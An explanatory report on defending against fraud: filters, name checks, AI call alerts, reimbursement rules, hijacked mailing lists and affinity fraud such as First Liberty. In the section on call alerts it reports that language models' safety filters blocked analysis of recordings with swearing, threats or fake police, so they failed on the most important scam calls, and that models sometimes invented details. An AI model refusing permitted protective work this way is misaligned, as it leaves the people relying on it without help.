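Even a 90% accurate detector would be hard to use on its own. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 calls a day, ten of them from voice clones, and a detector correctly identifies 90% of both the cloned and the genuine calls. It will flag nine clones and about 10,000 genuine customers. The bank could reasonably ask flagged callers an extra security question, but it couldn't hang up on them.

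### Filters, caller checks and payee names

Spam filters are better established. Tan, See and Kok (2025), in *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)*, cite studies from 2020 in which email filters were more than 90% accurate. Those studies predate chatbots that can reword a message for every recipient, but filters also check who is sending, how many messages are going out and where the links lead, which AI does less to disguise. Filters are weakest against messages from genuine accounts, such as a supplier's hacked mailbox, because checks on the sender will find nothing wrong.

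Caller authentication is meant to detect fake numbers on caller ID. In the American system, the phone company where a call starts signs it to show whether the caller has the right to use the number, and the company that delivers the call checks the signature. Like Content Credentials, the signature identifies an origin but doesn't show whether the message is honest. A criminal who rents a real number can get a valid signature, and signatures can be lost when a call passes through older equipment.

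Australia has tackled text messages in a similar way. Since 1 July 2026, organisations have had to register the name that appears at the top of their texts, so a criminal can't simply type in the name of a bank (Darko, 2026, *Finally! Text Scammers Just Lost Their Biggest Weapon in Australia*, local radio). Good public figures on how many frauds either measure prevents are hard to find.

Voice recognition has a better record than one might expect now that voices can be cloned. Some banks use it to check that a caller's voice matches the account holder's, and UK Finance calls it effective. Unauthorised fraud through telephone banking fell by 53% in 2025 to £7.9 million, the lowest on record, though some of the fall is because fewer people now bank by phone.

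Payee-name checks come closest to helping with authorised fraud. When Priya, the roofers' bookkeeper, types a supplier's name and a new account number, her bank asks the receiving bank whether the two match. If the account belongs to someone else, she gets an alert before she pays. British banks have offered the check for several years, and banks in the euro area have had to offer one since October 2025.

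Whether software helps depends on the scam. UK Finance distinguishes cases in which a criminal diverts money meant for someone else, such as a real supplier, from cases in which the customer pays the person they meant to pay, but that person is a fraudster.

| | Diverted payments | Payments to a swindler the customer chose |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Fake invoices, fake bosses, fake police or bank staff | Fake investments, shops, romances and advance fees |
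| Losses in 2025 | £139 million | £437 million |
| Trend | From over half of authorised losses in 2020 to under a quarter | Up 35% in a year, with record losses for all four types |
| Does the name match? | Often not | Usually yes |

We would expect this pattern if name checks work, but it doesn't prove that they do, for the same reasons that the fall in impersonation losses doesn't prove that the adverts worked. Callers can explain a mismatch away, for instance by claiming that a "safe account" is always in an officer's name. An association should tell its members to stop and ring the supplier if the name doesn't match, and that a match doesn't show whether an investment is real.

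### Alerts during a call

Google already offers alerts on its Pixel phones during suspicious calls. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can detect a demand for secrecy or gift cards in the conversation even if the caller's voice sounds perfectly real. The technique looks promising in small tests. *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* (2026) used 100 calls. From uncorrected transcripts, one model identified 98% of the scam calls and raised no false alarms.

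Models did worse when they worked from the recordings. Their safety filters blocked calls that contained swearing, threats or criminals posing as the police, so the models failed on the calls that mattered most. Developers can presumably fix this, but it shows the need to test alerts on nasty calls as well as polite ones.

Warning people in time is harder. *One Size Fits All?* (2025), which proposes removing personal details from calls before a model analyses them, describes a trade-off between accuracy and speed in its review of earlier work. The first minute of a call may contain too little evidence of a scam, but by the tenth the victim may already have paid. Earlier researchers also found that models missed many scams and sometimes invented details. Some people will also refuse to let software listen to their private calls, which these alerts require.

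An alert also has to change what the listener does. In an experiment with people, *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) found that a scam-detection assistant made participants more suspicious during scams and kept them suspicious. That is useful if they then hang up and call back. Tests of such tools should also measure suspicion during genuine calls, because people will soon switch off an alert that sounds whenever a hospital calls.

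### AI assistants that explain a suspicious chat

Most assistants give a verdict on whether a chat is a scam. Tan and colleagues instead built a program that predicts what a scammer would write next and shows the prediction privately to the user. If the other person then writes much the same thing, the user has evidence of a scam. If the prediction looks absurd, the chat is probably genuine.

In one study, 78 people judged eight chats, half of them scams. 42 of the participants also saw a scam score and a predicted reply with each chat. In a separate test with the same participants, the assisted group instead read a chatbot's verdict and its reasons.

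| Chats judged correctly | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Score and predicted reply: all eight chats | 89.6% | 95.2% |
| Score and predicted reply: scams only | 88.2% | 97.0% |
| Score and predicted reply: genuine chats only | 91.0% | 93.5% |
| Score and predicted reply: the job scam | 64% | 95% |
| Verdict with reasons: all eight chats | 95.1% | 93.5% |

The job scam accounted for the largest part of the benefit. People already recognised the other three scams at least 94% of the time, so they had little room to improve. The improvement on the job scam is a good sign for job seekers, who often have doubts about an offer but need the work. The verdict with reasons made no significant difference.

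The experiment shows the most that such a tool might achieve, because Tan and colleagues set the scores by hand so that they were always right and wrote the predictions by rewording the scammer's real next message. Even with the correct answer in front of them, participants got about one chat in 20 wrong. The two groups also differed in age, and adjusting for that and other differences cuts the gain on the job scam from 31 percentage points to about 23, roughly half of the total gain across the eight chats.

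Tan and colleagues also report that people under 25, who did worst on the job scam, were the least likely to find the predictions helpful. They call this a paradox in which those who most need help are least open to it. But the margins of error in their tables imply that only one of the 42 people who got help was under 25, so the finding reflects one person's opinion.

In a smaller test, 20 volunteers supplied their own past chats. The team's model, trained on scam conversations, wrote a fitting reply in 14 of 16 scams, but also in 4 of 14 ordinary chats. If a fitting reply counted as a warning sign, more than a quarter of the ordinary chats would have raised a false alarm.

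A librarian can use the same idea without software. Someone who has heard many of these stories can say, "I think he'll ask for gift cards next, and tell you not to mention it to the bank." Seeing that prediction come true may persuade the person more than being told it's a scam. Nobody seems to have tested this face to face. An AI assistant on a phone is available at midnight, but the person still has to open it.

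### Ten thousand attempts

Since no single defense is enough, an organiser needs some idea of how much each one adds. Suppose that criminals make 10,000 attempts. A filter stops 90% of them, and 5% of the people who receive the rest would pay. Warnings cut that by a fifth. Bank staff see 6% of the payments and stop 60% of those. If the layers fail independently, the number of people who pay is

N × (1 − f) × p × (1 − w) × (1 − cs),

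where N is the number of attempts, f the share that the filter stops, p the share of recipients who would pay, w the cut from warnings, c the share of payments that reach a counter and s the share of those that staff stop.

| Illustrative numbers | 90% filter | 95% filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Reach a person | 1,000 | 500 |
| That person would pay | 50 | 25 |
| Would still pay after warnings | 40 | 20 |
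| Pay, after checks at the counter | 39 | 19 |

The 5% and the 60% are guesses. The one-fifth figure is slightly more than the fall in repeat payments that the postal inspectors achieved with six mailings. The 6% is the branch share of British authorised losses. Branches account for only about 1% of the number of payments, because people send large sums at a branch and small ones on their phones.

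On these assumptions, the filter stops most of the fraud. Raising its effectiveness from 90% to 95% would save 19 more people. Doubling the effect of the warnings would save about ten more, and counter staff who caught every fraud would save one more than they do now. An organisation that can fund only one improvement should apparently choose the filter.

However, a stricter filter also blocks more genuine messages. A library's warning about callers who ask for bail money and gift cards uses many of the same words as the scam, so the filter may block it too.

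### When the layers fail together

The calculation also assumes that the attempts a filter misses are no more dangerous than those it catches. In practice, filters are better at catching crude attempts. Suppose that 9,000 of the 10,000 attempts are crude and would fool 4% of people, and that the other 1,000 are tailored and would fool 14%. The average is still 5%. If the filter stops 95% of the crude attempts but only 45% of the tailored ones, it stops 90% overall.

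The filter then lets through 450 crude attempts and 550 tailored ones, and 95 people would pay instead of 50. The same warnings and counter checks reduce that to 73. With a filter that also stopped 95% of attempts, but caught every crude one and half of the tailored ones, 54 people would still pay after the warnings and checks.

| People who pay, out of 10,000 attempts | 90% filter | 95% filter |
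|---|---|---|
| Filter misses crude and tailored attempts equally | 39 | 19 |
| Filter misses mostly tailored attempts | 73 | 54 |

Each layer performs the same on average in both rows, but the better filter now removes only about a quarter of the losses instead of half. Warnings and counter checks save about 22 people instead of 11, if they work equally well on tailored scams. They may not, because callers often prepare the customer for the teller, as Sharon Brightwell's caller did.

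Human and software defenses can also strengthen one another. A teller who reports a scammer's account number lets every bank block it, and an early victim who forwards a scam message gives the filter an example to learn from. These reports are most valuable for tailored and new scams, because software has the fewest examples of them.

### A model of truth-tellers and investigators

The discussion so far has assumed that the number and quality of attempts are fixed, but criminals do more of whatever pays. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026) simulates this with 900 computer agents. Each agent deceives, tells the truth without checking others, or tells the truth and loses a few points to investigate what others say. Agents score points when they meet and tend to copy those who score better.

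In the main version, a deceiver gains 0.1 points from a truth-teller, an investigator gains 0.15 from a deceiver, and a truth-teller gains 0.25 over an investigator, who loses points on an unnecessary check. Each strategy therefore beats one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock, paper, scissors, and the population cycles among them. Song and colleagues then added some agents that never change strategy, to represent AI systems that either always tell the truth or always investigate.

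| How agents are connected | Most deceivers among the other agents, with fixed truth-tellers | Most truth-tellers among the other agents, with fixed investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Each has four neighbours | 85%, when 13% are fixed | 66%, when 29% are fixed |
| A few have most of the connections | 89%, when 2% are fixed | 74%, when 1% are fixed |
| Everyone meets everyone | 70%, when 30% are fixed | 80%, when 20% are fixed |

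Fixed truth-tellers made deception more common because they gave deceivers a steady supply of easy targets, while fixed investigators made it less common. Adding more fixed agents beyond the levels in the table weakened these effects.

This result comes from a model and uses no data on people. The model's investigators never make mistakes, but library staff do. Its truth-tellers only tell the truth, while a good warning also tells people how to check. The sensible way to use the model is to ask whether a programme gets more people to check or only circulates more accurate leaflets.

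### Whether education shifts the burden onto victims

Some critics object to fraud education on moral grounds. If the public message is that people should learn to spot scams, anyone who loses money appears to be at fault, while the bank that sent the money, the platform that sold the advert and the phone company that carried the call, which all made money, appear to have done nothing wrong. Education also helps unequally. In the investment-fraud trial by Burke and colleagues, a reminder lesson did almost nothing for the people with the lowest test scores, who needed it most. Which? (2026), the British consumer organisation, says platforms let fraudsters "run rampant" while consumers pay.

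Supporters can reply that people are getting scam calls now, whatever the law may later require, and that those who know to hang up are better off than those who don't. Much of what intermediaries do also saves targets work. A trade association that checks a supplier's new bank details once spares 200 bookkeepers from doing it. But targets are best placed to do some checks themselves, such as calling their own grandson.

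The objection is a good reason not to offer education in place of legal duties, but it isn't a reason to stop teaching. Education helps people as long as those who ignore the lesson and pay a scammer still get their money back. If the bank uses its leaflet as grounds to refuse a refund, education shifts the cost of the fraud onto the victim.

### Britain's repayment rule

British law now largely passes this test. Since October 2024, payment firms have had to reimburse eligible victims of authorised fraud, with the sending and receiving firms sharing the cost (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). The rule covers up to £85,000 for individuals, charities and very small businesses that pay a British account through the usual domestic transfer systems. Priya's £18,000 would qualify if the roofing firm is small enough.

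In the rule's first 18 months, victims got back 88% of the money lost in cases it covers, and firms rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had been careless, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Firms settled 82% of claims within five working days.

The rule also seems to have reduced fraud. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, an evaluation commissioned by the regulator, estimates that losses through Faster Payments, the main transfer system, fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports nearly 35,000 fewer scams and says the firms with the most fraud beforehand improved most.

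Losses fell by a fifth, while UK Finance's total rose by 19%. The figures differ partly because UK Finance also counts international transfers, transfers within one bank and payments by larger companies. Which? says growth was especially sharp in international and same-bank transfers, which the rule does not cover. Criminals may have steered victims towards these transfers, in which case the £73 million overstates the benefit to the country as a whole.

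Opponents had warned that people would become careless if they knew they would be repaid. The evaluation found no significant sign of this, or of firms leaving the market, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy finds reduction* (2026). But the evaluation covered only the first year, and customers may take longer to learn about their rights.

The banks' main complaint is that they pay for frauds that start elsewhere. In the first half of 2026, 58% of authorised cases began online and 16% by phone or text, and each route accounted for a third of the losses. UK Finance wants technology and telecoms companies to contribute money and face stricter duties, such as checking the identity of sellers on online marketplaces. It would benefit from this, but a platform can remove an advert before anybody sees it, while a bank can only stop the payment.

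### Australia's duties on platforms and phone companies

Australia has gone further in this direction. Its Scams Prevention Framework, which took effect on 1 July 2026, makes banks, phone companies and digital platforms legally accountable for scam prevention (Gupta 2026, *Banks, telcos and digital platforms are now legally accountable for scam prevention*). They must prevent, detect, disrupt and report scams (Libatique 2026, *Scams Prevention Framework applications open for AFCA membership*).

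Unlike the British rule, the framework doesn't promise repayment. A victim has to complain that a company fell short of its duties, and several companies may blame one another. Libatique (2026) explains in *AFCA-TIO agreement puts cross-sector scam liability in focus* that the financial and telecoms ombudsmen made an agreement in September about handling such cases, and that the new system could change who bears the losses. Martin (2026) reports in *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework* that the financial ombudsman will hear complaints under the framework only from March 2027. There are therefore no results to compare with Britain's yet.

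A community group in either country can help people use these rights. Many victims don't know they can claim, or are too ashamed to. In Britain, the deadline for claiming is 13 months after the payment.

### Which tasks suit software, people or both

| Task | Who should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block mass messages and known scam numbers | Software | It has to happen millions of times a day, before anyone reads or answers |
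| Stop payments with stolen cards or from strange devices | Software | The payment looks different from the customer's own |
| Check that a name matches an account | Software, then a person | The mismatch is automatic, but somebody has to find out the reason |
| Question an unusual payment by the real customer | Software, then a person | Software can pick one payment out of thousands, and a person can ask about it |
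| Judge a doubtful picture or video | A person, with a detector as one clue | Detectors fail on new generators, and the source can often be asked |
| Notice a new scam and describe it | People, then software | People report the first cases, and filters can then block the rest |
| Confirm a supplier's new bank details | A person | It takes a call to a number from before the request |
| Explain a suspicious chat at midnight | Software, then a person the next day | No helpdesk is open, but the person may need more than a verdict |
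| Calm a frightened parent or talk to someone in love | A person | The difficulty is fear or hope, and correct information may not change either |

The shared tasks are most likely to go wrong when the software hands over to staff. If it flags too many payments, tired staff will approve them all, just as Priya might approve a twelfth request after eleven harmless delays. If it flags a payment without giving a reason, the caller from the bank can only ask "Is this really you?", and the customer will truthfully say yes. A more useful flag would show that the payee is new, the sum is ten times the customer's usual transfer and the customer has been on the phone for 40 minutes. Staff could then begin by asking who is on the other line.

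## Protecting the trusted channel from impostors and errors

Criminals have a strong motive to attack any messenger that people trust. Fraudsters who write to the 200 member firms of the roofers' association one at a time might deceive three in a year. A single message that seemed to come from the association, announcing a supplier's new bank details, would deceive ten if only one firm in twenty acted on it. At £18,000 an invoice, the fraudsters would take about £180,000 from firms that thought they were being careful.

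A trusted channel can fail in four ways. An impostor can use its name, a criminal can take over its mailing list or accounts, an insider can exploit its members, and honest staff can make mistakes.

### Impostors who borrow a trusted name

Martin Lewis, a British financial journalist, founded the consumer site MoneySavingExpert. *Martin Lewis says Meta scam ads stealing his name* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Lewis's television programme averages 2.5 million viewers and that about 9.5 million people get the site's newsletter. In 2024 Action Fraud, then Britain's national fraud-reporting centre, received 537 reports about adverts that used someone else's name. Lewis featured in 44% of them and Elon Musk in 40%.

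Lewis sued Facebook over such adverts in 2018 and settled after the company agreed to give £3 million to an anti-scam project and build a reporting tool. The BBC's *Martin Lewis says deepfake scam of him is 'frightening'* describes the first deepfake video of him, which he saw in 2023. By April 2026 he was calling the problem "worse than ever".

Sproson (2026), in *Beware these AI-generated scam ads falsely featuring Martin Lewis*, describes a current scam in which a fake BBC news story, with AI-generated pictures of Lewis, promises to turn about £200 into £30,000. Versions in other countries use other celebrities. Readers reported seeing the scam in paid adverts on the websites of The Guardian and The Times, presumably placed by automated advertising networks rather than chosen by an editor. A small newsletter that fills its spare space from such a network runs the same risk.

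The impostors also work offline. Sproson's *Martin Lewis scam adverts* quotes people who had calls from someone claiming to be from MoneySavingExpert, and one who met a doorstep seller with the site's name on his badge. Another reader's 85-year-old mother was filling in her details for a fake investment and wouldn't listen to her family, because she believed Lewis had recommended it.

Lewis's main defence is a rule that he never does adverts, so any advert with him in it is fake. In November 2026 he changed his profile picture to one with "I DON'T DO ADS" written across his forehead, according to LADbible's *Martin Lewis issues urgent warning over ads using his face* (2026). The rule works however good the deepfake is, because nobody has to judge whether the video looks real.

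People still have to remember in time that Lewis doesn't endorse such schemes. One man remembered only after he had tried to deposit £200 and his bank had declined the payment. Lewis also tells people to look for a verified badge and a large number of followers, but this advice is weaker because a criminal can take over a real account.

Any intermediary can adopt a rule about what it will never ask for. A library might say that it never asks for money or passwords by phone, text or email. The rule fails if the library then emails people a link to pay overdue fines, because they learn that the rule has exceptions.

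Fake bank fraud departments are a harder case because real ones do ring customers. British customers can hang up and dial 159, which connects them to their own bank. The register and the second-channel check help guard against fake law firms. Fake newsletters are also becoming easier to make. TechRadar's *Big Tech is failing to protect consumers against AI scams* (2025) reports that criminals use AI to copy the websites of Which? and the BBC.

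Impersonation also costs the person being imitated money. Lewis funds the equivalent of one full-time employee to deal with the fakes, which a county library could not afford. Schiffrin and Marwick include damage to public trust among the harms and argue that institutions should take more of the responsibility. According to Tobitt, Britain's rules on scam adverts will take effect in 2027 at the earliest and will cover only the largest platforms.

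### When criminals take over the real channel

A hijacked mailing list is more dangerous than a fake one because its messages come from the real address. The break-in often happens at a supplier. In September 2026, scammers targeted customers of three cryptocurrency businesses, Trezor, CoinTracking and BitBox, after a breach at Brevo, the company that handled their marketing emails. Arntz (2026) warns in *Crypto customers targeted by scammers after email marketing provider breach* that Brevo's other clients may also be at risk.

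Criminals can also alter a genuine website. *Card stealer found on 80 major US news sites* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that a criminal group hid code for stealing card details in a payment tool that about 80 American newspapers used. The code was live on their subscription pages from 13 to 22 November. Readers who checked the web address, as Sproson advises, would have found it correct but could still have had their card details stolen. That same month, attackers put malicious code on at least 178 websites for about 16 hours through another shared supplier (Cimpanu, 2026, *Hackers hijack Optimizely to deliver malware on 178 popular sites*).

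Signed mail helps against impostors but does little against a takeover. The signatures work like those on photographs, except that instead of relying on a certificate, the association publishes its public key in the records for its internet domain, the part of an email address after the @ sign. The association also publishes an instruction, called DMARC, for receiving systems to reject mail that uses its domain but fails the checks.

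A criminal can still register a similar-looking domain and send correctly signed mail from it. If he breaks into the association's mailing account, the mailing company will sign his messages as the association's own.

Expecting members to check every alert is also unrealistic. If an association sends one genuine alert a month and is hijacked once in five years, members would have to look up 60 genuine alerts to catch one fake. They can much more easily apply a fixed rule that alerts never contain a link, an attachment, bank details or a request for money. A hijacker would gain little without breaking the rule, and breaking it would show members that the alert is fake.

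An out-of-character message can also be a sign that a member's account has been hijacked. If a roofer everybody knows posts an investment tip or asks the group chat for a login code, someone should phone him to check that he sent the message.

Separate logins with a second proof of identity make a takeover less likely, as does requiring two people to release each mailing. If one happens anyway, the association should act in this order:

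1. Ring the mailing company and stop anything still waiting to go out.
2. Post a notice on the association's website, which should have a different password and preferably a different supplier.
3. Text or ring members, starting with those who handle payments, and tell anyone who has paid to ring their bank.
4. Change the passwords and remove any user nobody recognises.
5. Find out whether the criminal copied the list. In the EU and Britain, an organisation generally has 72 hours to report a breach that puts people at risk.

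The usual mistake is to send the apology first, from the account the criminal still controls.

### First Liberty, a fraud with genuine endorsements

Affinity fraud works without deepfakes because the trusted voices are real. First Liberty Building & Loan, of Newnan, Georgia, raised at least $140 million from about 300 investors, many of them conservative Christians.

1. Brant Frost IV, who ran the company, had been known in Georgia's Republican politics since 1988, when he organised the televangelist Pat Robertson's presidential campaign there. His son and daughter held party posts.
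2. From about 2014, First Liberty sold investments to the public, according to SEC's *Edwin Brant Frost IV and First Liberty Building & Loan LLC* (2025). The SEC, or Securities and Exchange Commission, regulates investments in the United States. Frost offered returns of up to 18%, which he said would come from short-term loans to businesses.
3. Most of the loans defaulted. From at least 2021 the company was a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with money from new ones. Investors who received their interest on time had good news to tell their friends.
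4. Frost spent more than $570,000 on political contributions, as U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Georgia's *First Liberty president charged with multi-million-dollar Ponzi scheme* sets out. The gifts strengthened his standing with the people whose opinion others followed.
5. In 2024 the company moved beyond "friends and family" and advertised on conservative radio and podcasts, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reports. One host, Erick Erickson, had already called the Frosts a good Christian family and told listeners to mention his name.
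6. The company closed in June 2025, and the SEC sued in July. According to Amy (2025), in *SEC says prominent Georgia Republican bank boss defrauded 300 investors*, it had only $2.67 million in cash at the end of May.
7. Frost pleaded guilty to wire fraud in May 2026. That October a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison and ordered him to repay more than $76 million, the sum that prosecutors say his victims lost (Associated Press' *Prominent Georgia Republican gets 15 years in prison* (2026) gives the details).

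The average investor put in nearly $500,000 and lost about $250,000. Michael Tinney, an estate agent, deposited $600,000 after hearing several hosts promote the company. He told Alabama Public Radio that the hosts had made it sound "pretty credible" (*Alleged political Ponzi scheme in Alabama leaves investors reeling*, 2025). Frost's son drove to Tinney's office to secure the investment.

Some trusted people were both victims and beneficiaries. Alabama's state auditor, Andrew Sorrell, says he and a political committee he controls lost money in First Liberty. His campaigns and two of his committees had received $80,000 in donations from the Frosts. Georgia fined the president of a conservative group $500,000 for his part in selling the investments to dozens of people, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026).

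A second-channel check would not have helped here, because anyone who called the radio station would have learned that the endorsement was genuine. Investors needed to check the investment itself, and the obvious place to do that was the state's securities office, where companies that issue promissory notes in Georgia are supposed to register.

### How affinity fraud spreads and what limits it

The SEC's *Stopping Affinity Fraud in Your Community* (2023) describes the usual pattern of affinity fraud. The swindler belongs to the group or pretends to, then persuades respected leaders, who recommend the scheme and often lose their own money. When the scheme collapses, victims tend to settle matters within the group, especially if a leader persuaded them to invest. The SEC's *Have Something in Common with Someone Selling an Investment?* adds that people may not want to embarrass the group, so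 the fraud continues and reaches more members.

The pattern appears across religions and parties. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Polices Affinity Fraudsters Despite Enforcement Sea Change* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the SEC had brought at least ten such cases in a year, with victims including Hindus in the San Francisco Bay Area and Nigerian Americans in Milwaukee. The accused in the SEC's *Arsalan Rawjani; Trade with Ayasa, LLC* (2025) was a community leader among Ismaili Muslims in North Texas. The SEC's *Leor Moshe, Jacob Goldman, Isaac Odes* (2026) alleges that three men raised about $47 million from more than 87 investors, mostly Orthodox Jews.

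An organiser should worry when members recommend an investment because of who runs it but can't explain how it makes money. Steady double-digit returns are another warning sign. The SEC advises looking up the seller's licence and the investment's registration, however honest the seller seems.

The safest policy for a congregation or association is never to recommend investments or let anyone sell them at its meetings. John Fredericks, another host who promoted First Liberty, says in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *First Liberty sold faith and MAGA loyalty. How conservative media helped* (2025) that he vetted the company thoroughly. He relied partly on the family's party positions and the company's advertising on bigger shows, so each endorsement made the next one easier to get.

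American law requires people who promote investments for pay to disclose who is paying them and how much. Disclosure is necessary but offers weak protection. Erickson praised the Frosts while discussing First Liberty as a sponsor of his show, and Judy Stanton and her husband still invested $450,000 after hearing him vouch for the Frosts.

### False alerts and innocent businesses

Honest mistakes can do similar damage. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent the state's mobile phones an alert about an incoming ballistic missile. He could send it without anyone else's approval. The agency had no correction ready, so it took 38 minutes to send one. It then began requiring two people to approve an alert.

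How a second person checks an alert matters more than whether there is one. An association that sends twelve alerts a year, with a serious mistake in one of every twenty drafts, will send out a bad alert about every 20 months. If a second person reads each draft and catches half of the mistakes, the interval grows to three years or so. If that person calls the original source and catches nine out of ten, it grows to about 17 years. These rates are guesses, but someone who only reads the draft can't tell that a plausible supplier name is wrong.

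Accusing an innocent business is a serious mistake. Which?'s *Social media deepfakes promote sham Quantum AI investment scheme* found that a Facebook page behind the adverts gave an address belonging to an unrelated London company. A newsletter that printed the address would have sent angry victims to that company. MoneySavingExpert's guide is more careful, advising readers to avoid some energy firms that use Martin Lewis's face without permission while noting that the firms may be genuine.

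Before naming a business in a warning, the association should call it on a number found independently. "Someone is using Hill Slates' name to ask for payments" is safer and usually more accurate than "Hill Slates is a scam". The association should also print "FAKE" across any picture of a scam advert, because people may crop out a caption before forwarding the picture.

Dated corrections also need a permanent location. Which? keeps its scam alerts on one web page, last updated on 28 October (Which?, 2026). An association can do the same and include its corrections and withdrawn alerts, so that someone who receives a screenshot of an old alert can check whether it still applies.

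### Warnings that look like phishing

Many genuine warnings are urgent, come unexpectedly and ask people to click a link and log in. People who follow them learn to follow fake ones too. After criminals stole the records of more than 140 million people from the American credit bureau Equifax in 2017, the company sent customers to a new website with an unfamiliar address. A software developer set up a near copy at an address with two words swapped, to show how easily a criminal could do the same. Equifax staff then posted the link to the copy on Twitter several times.

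The association should put its alerts page on its ordinary website from the start and print the address on membership cards. An alert can then end with "Look for Warning 7 on our website, or ring the office on the number on your card." The drawback is that fewer people will look than would click a link.

### Messengers who gain from their own warnings

Most organisations that warn about fraud have some stake in the subject. This can affect what they leave out, even when their warnings are true.

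| Who warns | What it may gain | What readers can look for |
|---|---|---|
| A bank | Fewer refunds to pay, and more pressure on technology companies | Does the warning explain how victims can claim their money back? |
| A security company | Sales | Do the free precautions come before the product? |
| A trade association | Work for its members | Does it describe bad conduct, or just tell people to avoid non-members? |
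| A newsletter | Money from sponsors | Does it name them, and did they choose the subject? |

A roofers' association has a conflict of interest when it warns householders about cold-calling roofers. A warning about men who demand cash for urgent repairs protects people, but adding "always use one of our members" also makes it an advert that takes work from honest roofers outside the association. A trading standards officer or librarian would therefore be a better second approver than another roofer.

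Interested parties also pay for statistics. Which? quoted an estimate that social media companies made nearly £3.8 billion from scam adverts in 2025, and discloses in its notes that Revolut commissioned the research. Revolut, a payment firm, has to reimburse victims and would benefit if the platforms shared that cost. The estimate may be right, but readers need to know who paid for it. Platforms have the opposite interest. Tobitt cites a Reuters report, based on internal documents, that Meta earns $3.5 billion every six months from the scam adverts with the highest legal risk.

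Cimpanu's newsletter names its sponsor in the opening lines, which is better than a note at the bottom. MoneySavingExpert doesn't sell endorsements, but it earns commission on some links, which it marks, and belongs to the group that owns the comparison site MoneySuperMarket. A library or association can test advice by asking whether following it makes the reader spend money with whoever gave it. "Hang up and ring your bank" passes this test because the reader buys nothing from the adviser.

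### Messengers whom people see as partisan

Trust in scientists and the police already differs by party in the United States, and a messenger who takes sides can lose half their audience. In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. For *Political endorsement by a scientific journal and trust in science*, Floyd Zhang (2023) showed the endorsement to some of 4,260 Americans and unrelated news about the journal to the others.

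Trump supporters who saw the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less, and fewer of them asked for its articles on COVID-19 vaccines when Zhang offered them. They also trusted scientists in general less. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose, and the endorsement barely changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

A messenger's politics can also help. Pink and colleagues (2021), in *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, showed 1,480 unvaccinated Republicans an endorsement of COVID-19 vaccines by Republican politicians, one by Democratic politicians, or neither. Reported intentions to get vaccinated were 7% higher among those who saw the Republican endorsement than among those who saw the Democratic one, and 5.7% higher than among those who saw neither. The experiment did not measure whether participants got vaccinated. The result fits the American election study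 by Carey and colleagues, in which Republican judges influenced Republican voters.

First Liberty shows the danger of relying on this effect. David Cross, a financial adviser, says he reported the company to state authorities in 2024. He was also a party activist who later ran for chairman against a candidate the Frosts supported, so investors who heard his doubts could easily have dismissed them as part of a feud.

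A library that handles false election stories can protect itself by correcting claims about procedure, such as polling dates and how officials count votes, and leaving policy arguments alone. It should apply the same standard whichever side a falsehood favours and publish a list of its corrections. If nearly all of them concern one party, the library needs to explain how it chose them, since the imbalance may reflect the falsehoods in circulation. Asking a respected person from each party to sign the most sensitive corrections will probably help, though neither experiment tested a joint signature.

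### Six practices and their limits

No single practice covers all four kinds of failure.

| Practice | Impostor | Takeover | Fraud from inside | Honest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed place to check alerts | Helps if members use it | Helps if it has a separate login | No | Shows the latest version |
| No links or payment requests | Exposes most fakes | Exposes most fakes | Little | Stops alerts looking like phishing |
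| Two people approve | No | Helps unless the criminal controls the mailing company | Helps if one is outside the circle | Helps most if one rings the source |
| Signed mail | Stops exact copies of the address | No | No | No |
| Dated corrections | No | Helps afterwards | Helps afterwards | Limits the damage |
| Declared sponsors | No | No | Helps a little | No |

An association with no budget should start with the rule against links and payment requests, which costs nothing and helps against both impostors and takeovers. It should then add two-person approval. A second approver who calls the source would spend about four hours a year on this, at 20 minutes per alert.

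Two-person approval usually breaks down in August, when the second approver is on holiday. An urgent report comes in, and the first approver uses their colleague's password to approve the alert alone. The association can avoid this by naming a third approver in advance, or by sending members only a question until somebody else can check the facts.
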